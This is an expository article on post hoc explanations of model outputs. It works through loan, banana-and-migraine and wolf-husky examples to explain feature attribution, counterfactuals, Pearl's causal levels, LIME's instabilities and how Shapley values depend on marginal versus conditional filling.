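# Post hoc explanations of AI outputs: feature attribution, counterfactuals and the limits of causal readings

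## What a post hoc explanation is and what it can be about

A post hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output that someone produces after the model is trained, either by running a separate procedure on the model or by sending it another request. A bank that refuses a loan because of a computer's score may have to give the applicant such an explanation, and a doctor may want one before acting on a computer's diagnosis. The two main kinds are feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs, and counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Neither kind alters the model or requires the reader to follow its arithmetic.

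### A formula that anyone may see and nobody can use

A trained model is a function, usually written f. It takes a list of numbers x, one for each feature (an income, a word, a patch of an image), and returns an output f(x), such as a score or a probability. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant with three features: she is 32 years old, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank refuses her. They leave the bank's formula open, so suppose a very simple one:

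f(x) = 0.25 × age + 0.8 × income + 1 × balance

Income and balance are in thousands of dollars. The bank lends to anyone who scores 62 or more, and the applicant scores 8 + 40 + 4 = 52.

Anyone can read this model, but few models in use are so small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features. Even this small network had 941 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nothing about it was secret, and a patient person could print the weights and work out any prediction by hand. But a student with a low predicted grade would learn nothing from the printout, because each weight acts only in combination with hundreds of others. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that a dump of every weight and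 intermediate value is in a sense a complete explanation, but they add that people can't understand it except for the most trivial problems.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test for whether a person can read a model: they should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Passing depends on the model's size rather than its type. A linear model with thousands of features fails, as does a deep decision tree, although both types have a reputation for being readable. A compact neural network may come closer to passing than either. A person can often still follow one applicant's path through a tree that is far too big to take in whole. The experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) apply the same test by capping the depth of their standard decision trees.

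Post hoc explanation is for models that people can't understand by inspecting them directly. Some post hoc methods explain one output, and others describe the model's behaviour in general. An applicant refused a loan by a bank that uses a model needs an explanation of her own refusal. An inspector deciding whether the bank may use the model at all needs the general description.

Methods also differ in the information they use. A result-based explanation uses only inputs and outputs. Researchers change an input, run the model and record the output. With other methods, researchers try to describe the steps in between. For instance, they may find a group of units inside a network that seems to produce some behaviour, then disable those units to see whether the behaviour stops. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that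 "this unit controls that behaviour" is already a causal claim, and that researchers often make it when they have shown only a correlation.

Result-based explanations are attractive because they work on any model, including one whose owner won't reveal its internals. One weakness is that infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, though only one matches the process that produced it. Sheh and Monteath compare this to curve fitting, where infinitely many curves pass through a single data point. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model does. The person who receives the explanation may have no way to judge how faithful it is.

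### One refusal, explained in two ways

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output, measured from a reference input x′ called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes most methods as dividing the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Suppose the bank's average applicant is 40, earns $60,000 and has $10,000 in the account, for a score of 68. The refused applicant scores 16 points lower. Her age accounts for −2 of the difference, her income for −8 and her balance for −6, so income looks like the main reason. If the baseline is instead the average applicant who only just passed (36 years old, $55,000, $9,000, score 62), the difference is 10 points, of which age accounts for −1, income for −4 and balance for −5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but balance now looks like the main reason.

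Lenders in the United States had this choice of baseline decades before the current methods existed. The law requires them to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes official guidance, first published in 1985, that suggests two ways to find those reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. These are the two baselines just used, and in this example they give different main reasons for the refusal. The arithmetic is easy here because each feature adds its points separately. When features interact, a further rule is needed to divide the difference among them, and Shapley values are the best known. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's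 behaviour near the case being explained.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have given a different output. In the example of Günther and colleagues, the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000, which would bring her to exactly 62 in the formula above. An income of $62,500 would do the same. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so the explainer has to choose. Wachter and colleagues ask for the one that alters the values as little as possible while all other variables stay constant, but which one that is depends on how the change is measured. The extra $10,000 of balance is smaller in dollars than the extra $12,500 of income, but ten times larger as a share of what she has now (250% against 25%). For a model with no readable formula, a computer has to search for such changes.

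People who ask for an explanation may want to know how a model turns an input into an output, or why it gave one output rather than another, such as refusing a loan instead of granting it. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, classifies attribution under "how" and counterfactuals under "why", though this classification is open to dispute.

### Observing a value and setting it

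Both kinds of explanation use causal words, such as when income *contributed* to a decision or a higher balance *would have changed* it. The difference between observing a value and setting it helps clarify what someone claims by using these words.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has three variables. A woman called Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, K, without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work, B, and also likely to get a migraine, M. A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, shows this as

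B ← K → M

There is no arrow from the banana to the migraine. The deficiency is present on 20% of mornings. On those mornings, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other mornings, both probabilities are 0.1.

Over 1,000 mornings, Cheryl is deficient on 200 and eats a banana on 180 of those. On the other 800 mornings, she eats one on 80. Migraines follow on 170 of the 260 banana mornings (162 when she is deficient and 8 when she is not), a rate of 0.65. On mornings without a banana, the rate is about 0.12. Anyone who only watched Cheryl would conclude that bananas are bad for her.

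Suppose she now eats a banana every morning as a matter of policy. The deficiency no longer has any say in it. She is deficient on 200 mornings out of 1,000 as before, those mornings bring 180 migraines, the other 800 bring 80, and the rate is 0.26. If she gives up bananas altogether the rate is also 0.26. Setting a variable from outside is an intervention. On the graph it removes every arrow that points into the variable, here the one from K to B, and with that arrow goes the link between bananas and migraines. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(B = 1), to keep it apart from the observation B = 1:

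P(M = 1 ∣ B = 1) ≈ 0.65

P(M = 1 ∣ do(B = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The second line weights the two migraine rates by the share of all mornings with the deficiency. The observed figure weights them by the share of banana mornings with the deficiency, which is 180 in 260, or 69%.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls the same levels seeing, doing and imagining. In Cheryl's case, the number is different at each level.

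| Level | Expression | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(M = 1 ∣ B = 1) | How likely is a migraine on a morning when she is seen to eat a banana? | 0.65 |
| Intervention | P(M = 1 ∣ do(B = 1)) | How likely is a migraine if she makes herself eat one? | 0.26 |
| Counterfactual | P(M = 1 had B been 0 ∣ B = 1, M = 1) | She ate a banana and got a migraine. Would she have got it without the banana? | 1 |

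The last answer is 1 because the graph has no arrow from banana to migraine, so whatever caused her migraine that morning would have caused it anyway.

Evidence from a lower level can't by itself answer a question on a higher one. No number of records of Cheryl's mornings would yield 0.26 without the graph, which is an assumption about how things work. An experiment can answer second-level questions without the graph, but Pearl notes that it can't answer third-level questions by itself, because nobody can give a patient a drug and also observe what would have happened to the same patient without it. Joshi and colleagues describe the levels as three questions about any A and B, which are whether they correlate, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case.

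### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

With a model, the third question is often easy to answer. To find out whether the applicant would have passed with a higher income, the bank enters a higher income, leaves age and balance unchanged, and runs f again. The input fields don't cause one another, so there are no causal arrows to remove, and if the output depends only on the input, the bank can rerun the identical case as often as it likes. Result-based explanations can therefore support genuine, exact counterfactual claims about the model.

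The sentence "With an income of $62,500, this applicant would have got the loan" can be a claim about the model or about the world. As a claim about the model, it means that changing the number in the income field would change the output. This is true, because the score would be 8 + 50 + 4 = 62. As a claim about the world, it means that the bank would have lent to her if she had actually come to earn $62,500, which may well be false. If she moved to another city for a job at that salary and spent $3,000 of her savings on the move, her score would be 8 + 50 + 1 = 59, and the bank would refuse her again. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. A new job raises an applicant's income but resets length of employment, so an applicant who changes jobs to reach the stated income can still be refused. An applicant who stays in the same job and waits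 for a raise may pass with a smaller raise than the explanation specified, because length of employment has grown in the meantime.

A second claim about the world, which is easier to miss, is that a higher income would make her more likely to repay. The model's score is supposed to track repayment, but nothing in f guarantees that a change that affects the score also affects repayment. Lipton gives the example of people who improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to American credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score but doesn't change their ability to pay a debt.

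Attributions have the same limit. Lipton observes that in a model of flu risk the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people at high risk get vaccinated more often and no other feature identifies them, being vaccinated can raise a person's risk score. A faithful attribution will show that increase, but it is not a good reason to skip the vaccine. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and people who use the methods rarely state those assumptions.

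When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they wrote that these statements describe what a decision-maker believes, "which need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That trust would indeed end if the person turned out to have a different birthday, but this doesn't show that Capricorns are trustworthy. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models of the world, which they considered hard to build and often unnecessary. Karimi disagrees, arguing that accurate and complete explanations require the true causal model of the system in question, and offers a proof. The proof establishes less than it seems to, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model.

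Who is right depends on what the applicant wants to do. Suppose she already earns $62,500 and the bank has $50,000 on file by mistake. Then the claim about the model is all she needs, because correcting the entry changes the decision. If the file is right and she is thinking of changing jobs to get the loan, she needs to know what else the new job would change, and f contains no information about that.

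## The wolf and husky classifier: explaining one prediction with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a bad image classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and used them to train a simple model on top of Google's Inception neural network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. A correct explanation of its predictions therefore had to include the snow, whereas with most models nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation would contain.

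The classifier was a test for LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a result-based feature attribution method from the same paper. LIME is still popular. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original by January 2025. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists LIME among the ways to find out why one patient received a particular prediction.

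### From a photograph to a few patches

One of the photographs shows a husky in snow, for which the classifier's output was "wolf". Explaining that output with LIME takes five steps:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make many copies, usually about 1,000, and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "wolf".
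4. Give each copy a sample weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original. The number σ is the kernel width. The smaller it is, the faster the sample weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a short linear formula that predicts the probability from the patches that are visible, and highlight the patches with the largest weights in that formula.

Fitting means choosing the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

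Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible. The squared difference measures the formula's error, and errors on copies close to the original get the most weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a formula with at most K patches and to infinity for a longer one, so K limits the formula's length. An exact search would take too long, so they choose the K patches with the Lasso, a standard statistical technique, and then fit the weights.

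To see what the weights mean, suppose a photograph has only three patches: snow on the left, snow on the right, and the dog. The classifier gives a wolf probability of 0.9 if any snow is visible and 0.1 otherwise. There are only eight possible copies, so LIME can use them all. Let D² be the number of grey patches and σ be 1.

| Left snow | Right snow | Dog | Wolf probability | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
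| visible | visible | visible | 0.9 | 1 |
| visible | visible | grey | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| visible | grey | visible | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| grey | visible | visible | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| visible | grey | grey | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| grey | visible | grey | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| grey | grey | visible | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| grey | grey | grey | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best linear formula is

g = 0.53 + 0.22 × left snow + 0.22 × right snow + 0 × dog

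This correctly shows that the output depends on the snow and not on the dog. Greying out only the left snow in the actual photograph would not change the wolf probability, because the right snow is still there. The 0.22 is instead a difference between averages across the weighted copies, where the wolf probability averages 0.9 when the left snow is visible and 0.68 when it is grey. With K = 1, the formula could include only one of the snow patches, and the data would give no basis for choosing between them.

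A patch's weight can also be much smaller than the effect of removing the patch. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if a whole shape is visible and 0 otherwise. They proved that when the kernel is wide and the shape extends over p patches, each of those patches gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). With four patches, each weight is about 1/8, although greying out any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0.

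In every case, the weights describe how the model responds to partly greyed-out pictures. The large weight on snow reflects the classifier and its 20 training photographs, so it isn't evidence about how to recognise a wolf.

### What 27 students concluded

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether LIME helps people notice the flaw. The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs but no explanations. Eight outputs were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had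 mentioned snow or the background.

Of the 27 students, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow rose from 12 to 25. These changes are large, but the group was small and already knew that models can pick up false cues. The flaw was also easy to see, because 12 students found it without any explanation and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it. There was no comparison group, so some students may have spotted the snow only because they looked at the photographs a second time.

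*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a later husky and wolf experiment, in which a control group saw images with highlights unrelated to the model. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), every real attribution method in the experiment did better than this control, so extra effort by participants is unlikely to be the only reason such explanations help.

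Evidence that LIME helps users is mixed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people could predict a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. With LIME, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for tabular data (rows of named values, like a loan application) but by only 1 point for text, which could easily be chance. People also had to predict what the model would do with an altered input, which is hard to do from weights like those in the snow example. On this task the gains were between 5 and 6 points, again too small to rule out chance.

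### Why the answer shifts

LIME can give different explanations of the same output, partly because it samples at random. A photograph with 100 patches has 2^100 possible copies, and two runs of LIME will use different selections of about 1,000.

Using more copies makes the result steadier, but most of them are still far from the original. In the standard software, a fair coin toss decides whether each patch stays visible or turns grey. With 100 patches, about 96% of copies have between 40 and 60 grey patches, and the chance of getting a copy with 20 or fewer is below one in a billion. A supposedly local explanation therefore comes almost entirely from pictures with about half their content missing. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show the effect on a photograph that a network correctly classified as a hyena with 99.46%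 probability. With 50 patches, LIME picked out clear regions. As they raised the number to 200, the network's output varied less across the copies, and the weights became small and nearly uniform. They propose sampling every number of visible patches equally often and then correcting for the change. One reason is that Shapley values give most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty copies, which coin tosses hardly ever produce.

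The weights also depend on the kernel width, σ. In the snow example, each snow patch has a weight of 0.22 when σ is 1, about 0.01 when σ is 0.5, and 0.40 when the kernel is very wide. All three weights are calculated correctly. They differ because greying out one snow patch makes no difference close to the original photograph but often does across all eight copies. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that a weight can change sign with the kernel width, so that a feature seems to support an output at one setting and oppose it at another. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to set the width.

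The choice of patches may have the largest effect. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on each page, changing only the random copies, and measured how closely the patch rankings agreed (1 means the same order every time). They also measured how much of the variation in the network's output the linear formula reproduced.

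| How they cut the page | Agreement between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.43 | 39% |
| SLIC, another method for photographs | 0.79 | 22% |
| Boxes around printed text | 0.93 | 56% |
| A plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 51% |

SLIC gives more repeatable rankings than Quickshift, but its formulas fit the network worse, so a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. Even the text boxes leave 44% of the variation unexplained.

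LIME looks steadier on ordinary photographs than on the documents. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran it ten times on each of 100 images with fixed patches and found an average agreement of 0.89, on a different scale whose maximum is also 1. Part of the difference is probably due to their measure, which compares only the ten patches with the largest average weights and so leaves out the many unimportant patches, whose order is mostly noise.

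Lindl and colleagues also found an error that repetition wouldn't reveal. LIME should have ranked a band-aid as the most important part of one photograph, but it never did with any of the eight colours they tried for covering patches. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis suggests that such failures happen because a patch can get a weight near zero if the covering colour resembles the original. *LIMEtree* (2020) raises this objection to LIME's explanation of the husky photograph. By default, LIME's software covers each patch with that patch's average colour, so a covered patch of snow still looks like snow. The objection weakens LIME's explanation as evidence, but the classifier's outputs on the 60 other photographs show independently that it relied on the background.

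### False cues that nobody suspects

Someone checking a real model may not know what the false cue is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation, though not with LIME. It tested four attribution methods that use gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel), a method called TCAV that measures a model's reliance on concepts the user chooses, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced an output.

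They planted cues in the training data, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of children before puberty, and trained networks to estimate bone age. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to images from other classes changed the output to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

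Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar each attribution method's maps were to one another or to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. With tagged hand X-rays, the maps for networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the ideal map, so a person who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion. With the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The methods also produced false alarms, since maps for normal networks, which didn't use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal tag map.

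When the X-rays had no tag, the maps for normal and tag-reliant networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown cue. Most of these maps differed by their scale, but a user who saw the difference still could not have traced it to a hospital tag.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A random selection of them received a warning about possible false cues. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a false cue were:

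| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed classifiers, but without a warning the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Even with a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject the classifiers.

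*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc methods may still detect unknown cues, and Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with LIME. They explained a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words with large weights included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects.

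LIME could expose this cue because in text each word is a separate feature. It can't isolate a cue that affects a whole image in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro", which no selection of patches could explain. A small cue can also be hard to detect when it is part of a larger patch. Many of the documents in Telnoff and colleagues' tests carry identification codes that reveal the document type. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. A person who doesn't suspect the codes has little reason to choose patches that would isolate them.

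## A function that ignores one of its inputs: what Shapley values measure

LIME's weights change with the kernel width and the choice of patches, and the method has no rule for choosing among the results. Shapley values look more secure, because a theorem singles them out as the only way to divide an output that has certain reasonable properties. But to calculate them, someone has to decide what to do about missing inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much depends on that decision with a very small function:

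f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. Half of the records in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, and Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between the inputs. One version of Shapley values gives all of it to x₁, and another splits it equally.

### Averaging over every order

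The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features, and the earnings of a set S of features, written v(S), are the output we would expect from the model if we knew only the values of those features. Features join the set one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. This credit can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

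*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a disease-risk model that outputs 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two symptoms occur independently, the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever raises the expected output to 40, and then learning about the cough raises it to 80. In this order the fever gets 20 points and the cough gets 40. The amounts swap in the other order, and averaging the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 30. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points, the equal split was the most common answer.

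For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list as follows:

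- Efficiency: the values add up to v of all features minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Using a single order can lower a feature's value when the feature comes to matter more. An older method for decision trees used only the order of the splits, from the top down. In the fever example, the tree splits on fever first, and this method gives the cough 40. Lundberg and colleagues then change the model so that a cough adds 10 to the risk, with or without a fever, and the new tree splits on cough first. The older method's value for the cough falls to 25, while the cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

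### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Shapley's theorem applies to any v, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the explainer has to fill the gap from data. With conditional filling, the explainer averages the model's outputs over only the records that match the known values. With marginal filling, the explainer overwrites the known inputs in every record with their known values, then averages the outputs for the altered records.

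Suppose only x₂ = 1 is known. The only matching records are (1, 1), so conditional filling gives an expected output of 1. Marginal filling turns the records into (0, 1) and (1, 1), half of each, for an expected output of 1/2. The two methods agree on every other set:

| Known inputs | v with conditional filling | v with marginal filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
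| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling, the first input in the order gets the full 1/2 and the second gets 0. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. With marginal filling, x₁ adds 1/2 in both orders and x₂ adds 0, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

Janzing and colleagues point out that the null-player rule applies to v, not f. Under conditional filling, x₂ adds something to v because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. It can therefore get credit without breaking the rule, even though it can't affect the output.

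Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a reason to prefer a particular method, because many different methods all produce Shapley values of some v. They also show the problem with real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and conditional filling gave nonzero values to the seven features that had zero weight in the model. The two kinds of filling are sure to agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are.

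### Overwriting an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling with a causal argument. They separate a real feature, such as a person's income, from the number that someone enters into the model. Normally the real feature determines the number, and the number affects the output. Overwriting the number cuts its link to the person, so it is an intervention in the sense of the banana example:

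E[Y ∣ X₂ = 1] = 1

E[Y ∣ do(X₂ = 1)] = 1/2

Here Y is the model's output and E is its average. x₂ = 1 is associated with a high output but doesn't contribute to it, as with Cheryl's bananas and her migraines. Conditional filling uses the first line and marginal filling uses the second.

The only causal assumption in this argument is that a program's inputs cause its output. The argument doesn't require knowing how income, age and savings affect one another in real life, so the resulting values support causal claims only about the model. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Entering higher sales raises the prediction, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in missing features using a causal graph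 so that the values can also support claims about the world.

### Combinations that never occur

To explain the input (1, 1), marginal filling runs the function on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This is harmless for a formula as simple as f, but a trained model was trained on no examples of such combinations, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary.

Suppose another model, g, gives the same outputs as f except that g(1, 0) = 9. The two models agree on every real case, because no real person could have the input (1, 0). Yet for the input (1, 1), marginal filling gives x₁ a value of 2.5 and x₂ a value of −2 under g, because it uses the output for (1, 0). Conditional filling gives each feature 1/4 for g, just as for f.

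*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. People often add such features to improve a model. Marginal filling draws the third feature without regard to the others, so its value will almost always differ from their product. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional filling, argues that a model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance. A dishonest developer can also exploit the problem. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally against realistic applicants but looked fair in the explanations, because they behaved differently on the odd combinations that marginal filling produces.

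Defenders of marginal filling can reply that the strange combinations are unavoidable. In *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a GitHub discussion, a developer of the most popular Shapley software considers a model that uses only one of two inputs that always match. Finding out which one by changing inputs and observing outputs requires trying combinations outside the data. If the two inputs will always match, which one the model uses makes no difference to anybody's result, and splitting the credit is reasonable. If they might differ, for example because one of two sensors could break, it matters a great deal which one the model uses.

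Conditional filling has its own problems. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a record in which every value is unique, as can easily happen with exact incomes and account balances. Once one feature is known, the only matching record is the one being explained. The first feature in each order therefore gets the whole difference, and all features get equal values, whatever the model does. To avoid this, researchers count similar values as matches or build a second model of how the features are related. The explanation then depends on those choices too.

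Kumar and colleagues add that conditional values change when a data set contains the same information twice. Suppose the disease-risk data have two cough columns that always agree. The model's output for every patient is unchanged, but fever now comes first in only a third of the orders. It adds 20 in those orders and 40 in the rest, so its value rises from 30 to 33.3. Each cough column gets 13.3, for a total of about 26.7, down from the 30 that cough had before.

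### A lender that uses postcodes but not ethnicity

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the better method depends on the purpose. It recommends marginal filling, which is true to the model, for finding out how a particular model behaves, and conditional filling, which is true to the data, for using a model to learn about relationships in the world.

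Chen and colleagues tested both recommendations. They first trained a linear model of loan default on data from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

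The second test used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a linear model that tends to keep only one gene from a group of similar ones. Conditional filling spread the credit within each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal filling did. Marginal filling gave similar results to conditional filling when they used it on a linear model that spreads weight across similar genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while conditional filling took six hours. Neither method distinguishes a gene that affects the response from one that is merely active alongside it, so the rankings are at best a list of candidates for experiments.

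The choice has legal and moral weight when a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity. Imagine a city with two districts and two ethnic groups of equal size, where 90% of each group live in their own district. Let x₁ be 1 for postcodes in the first district and x₂ be 1 for members of the first group, and let the model's score again be x₁. For a member of the first group who lives in the first district, the values are:

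| Filling | Postcode | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 0 correctly describes the model, because the applicant's score would be the same if she belonged to the other group but had the same postcode. The 0.2 arises because anyone who learned only her ethnicity would raise their estimate of her score from 0.5 to 0.9.

Someone looking for redlining, the practice of refusing loans to certain neighbourhoods and so to the groups who live there, would want to know about that 0.2. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, that an auditor who sees credit for ethnicity will wrongly conclude that the lender's model uses it. Both concerns are legitimate, and an auditor can address both by reporting the two values together. A simpler check is to compare the average scores of the two groups, which are 0.9 and 0.1. Anyone with access to the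 applicants' ethnicity can calculate these without Shapley values. Chen and colleagues also mention that an ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies.

Researchers even disagree about which version is now standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional filling as standard, while Whitehouse and colleagues write that marginal filling has become dominant, partly because of its causal interpretation and because the most common software uses it.

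### How SHAP makes the sum computable

Much of that software is based on SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They defined SHAP values with conditional filling, but because this was hard to calculate, they assumed that features were independent and used marginal filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling gives the right quantity and that trying to approximate conditional filling more accurately is a mistake.

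Even with a cheap way to calculate v, the number of sets is a problem. It doubles with each feature, and 30 features already have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's solution for models of any type, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with no penalty for complexity. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the sample weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which means that the formula has to match the model exactly for the original and for the copy with everything removed. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted weights are then the Shapley values.

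In the earlier example with two patches of snow and a dog, the six partly grey copies now all get the same sample weight, 1/3, and the fitted formula is

g = 0.1 + 0.4 × left snow + 0.4 × right snow + 0 × dog

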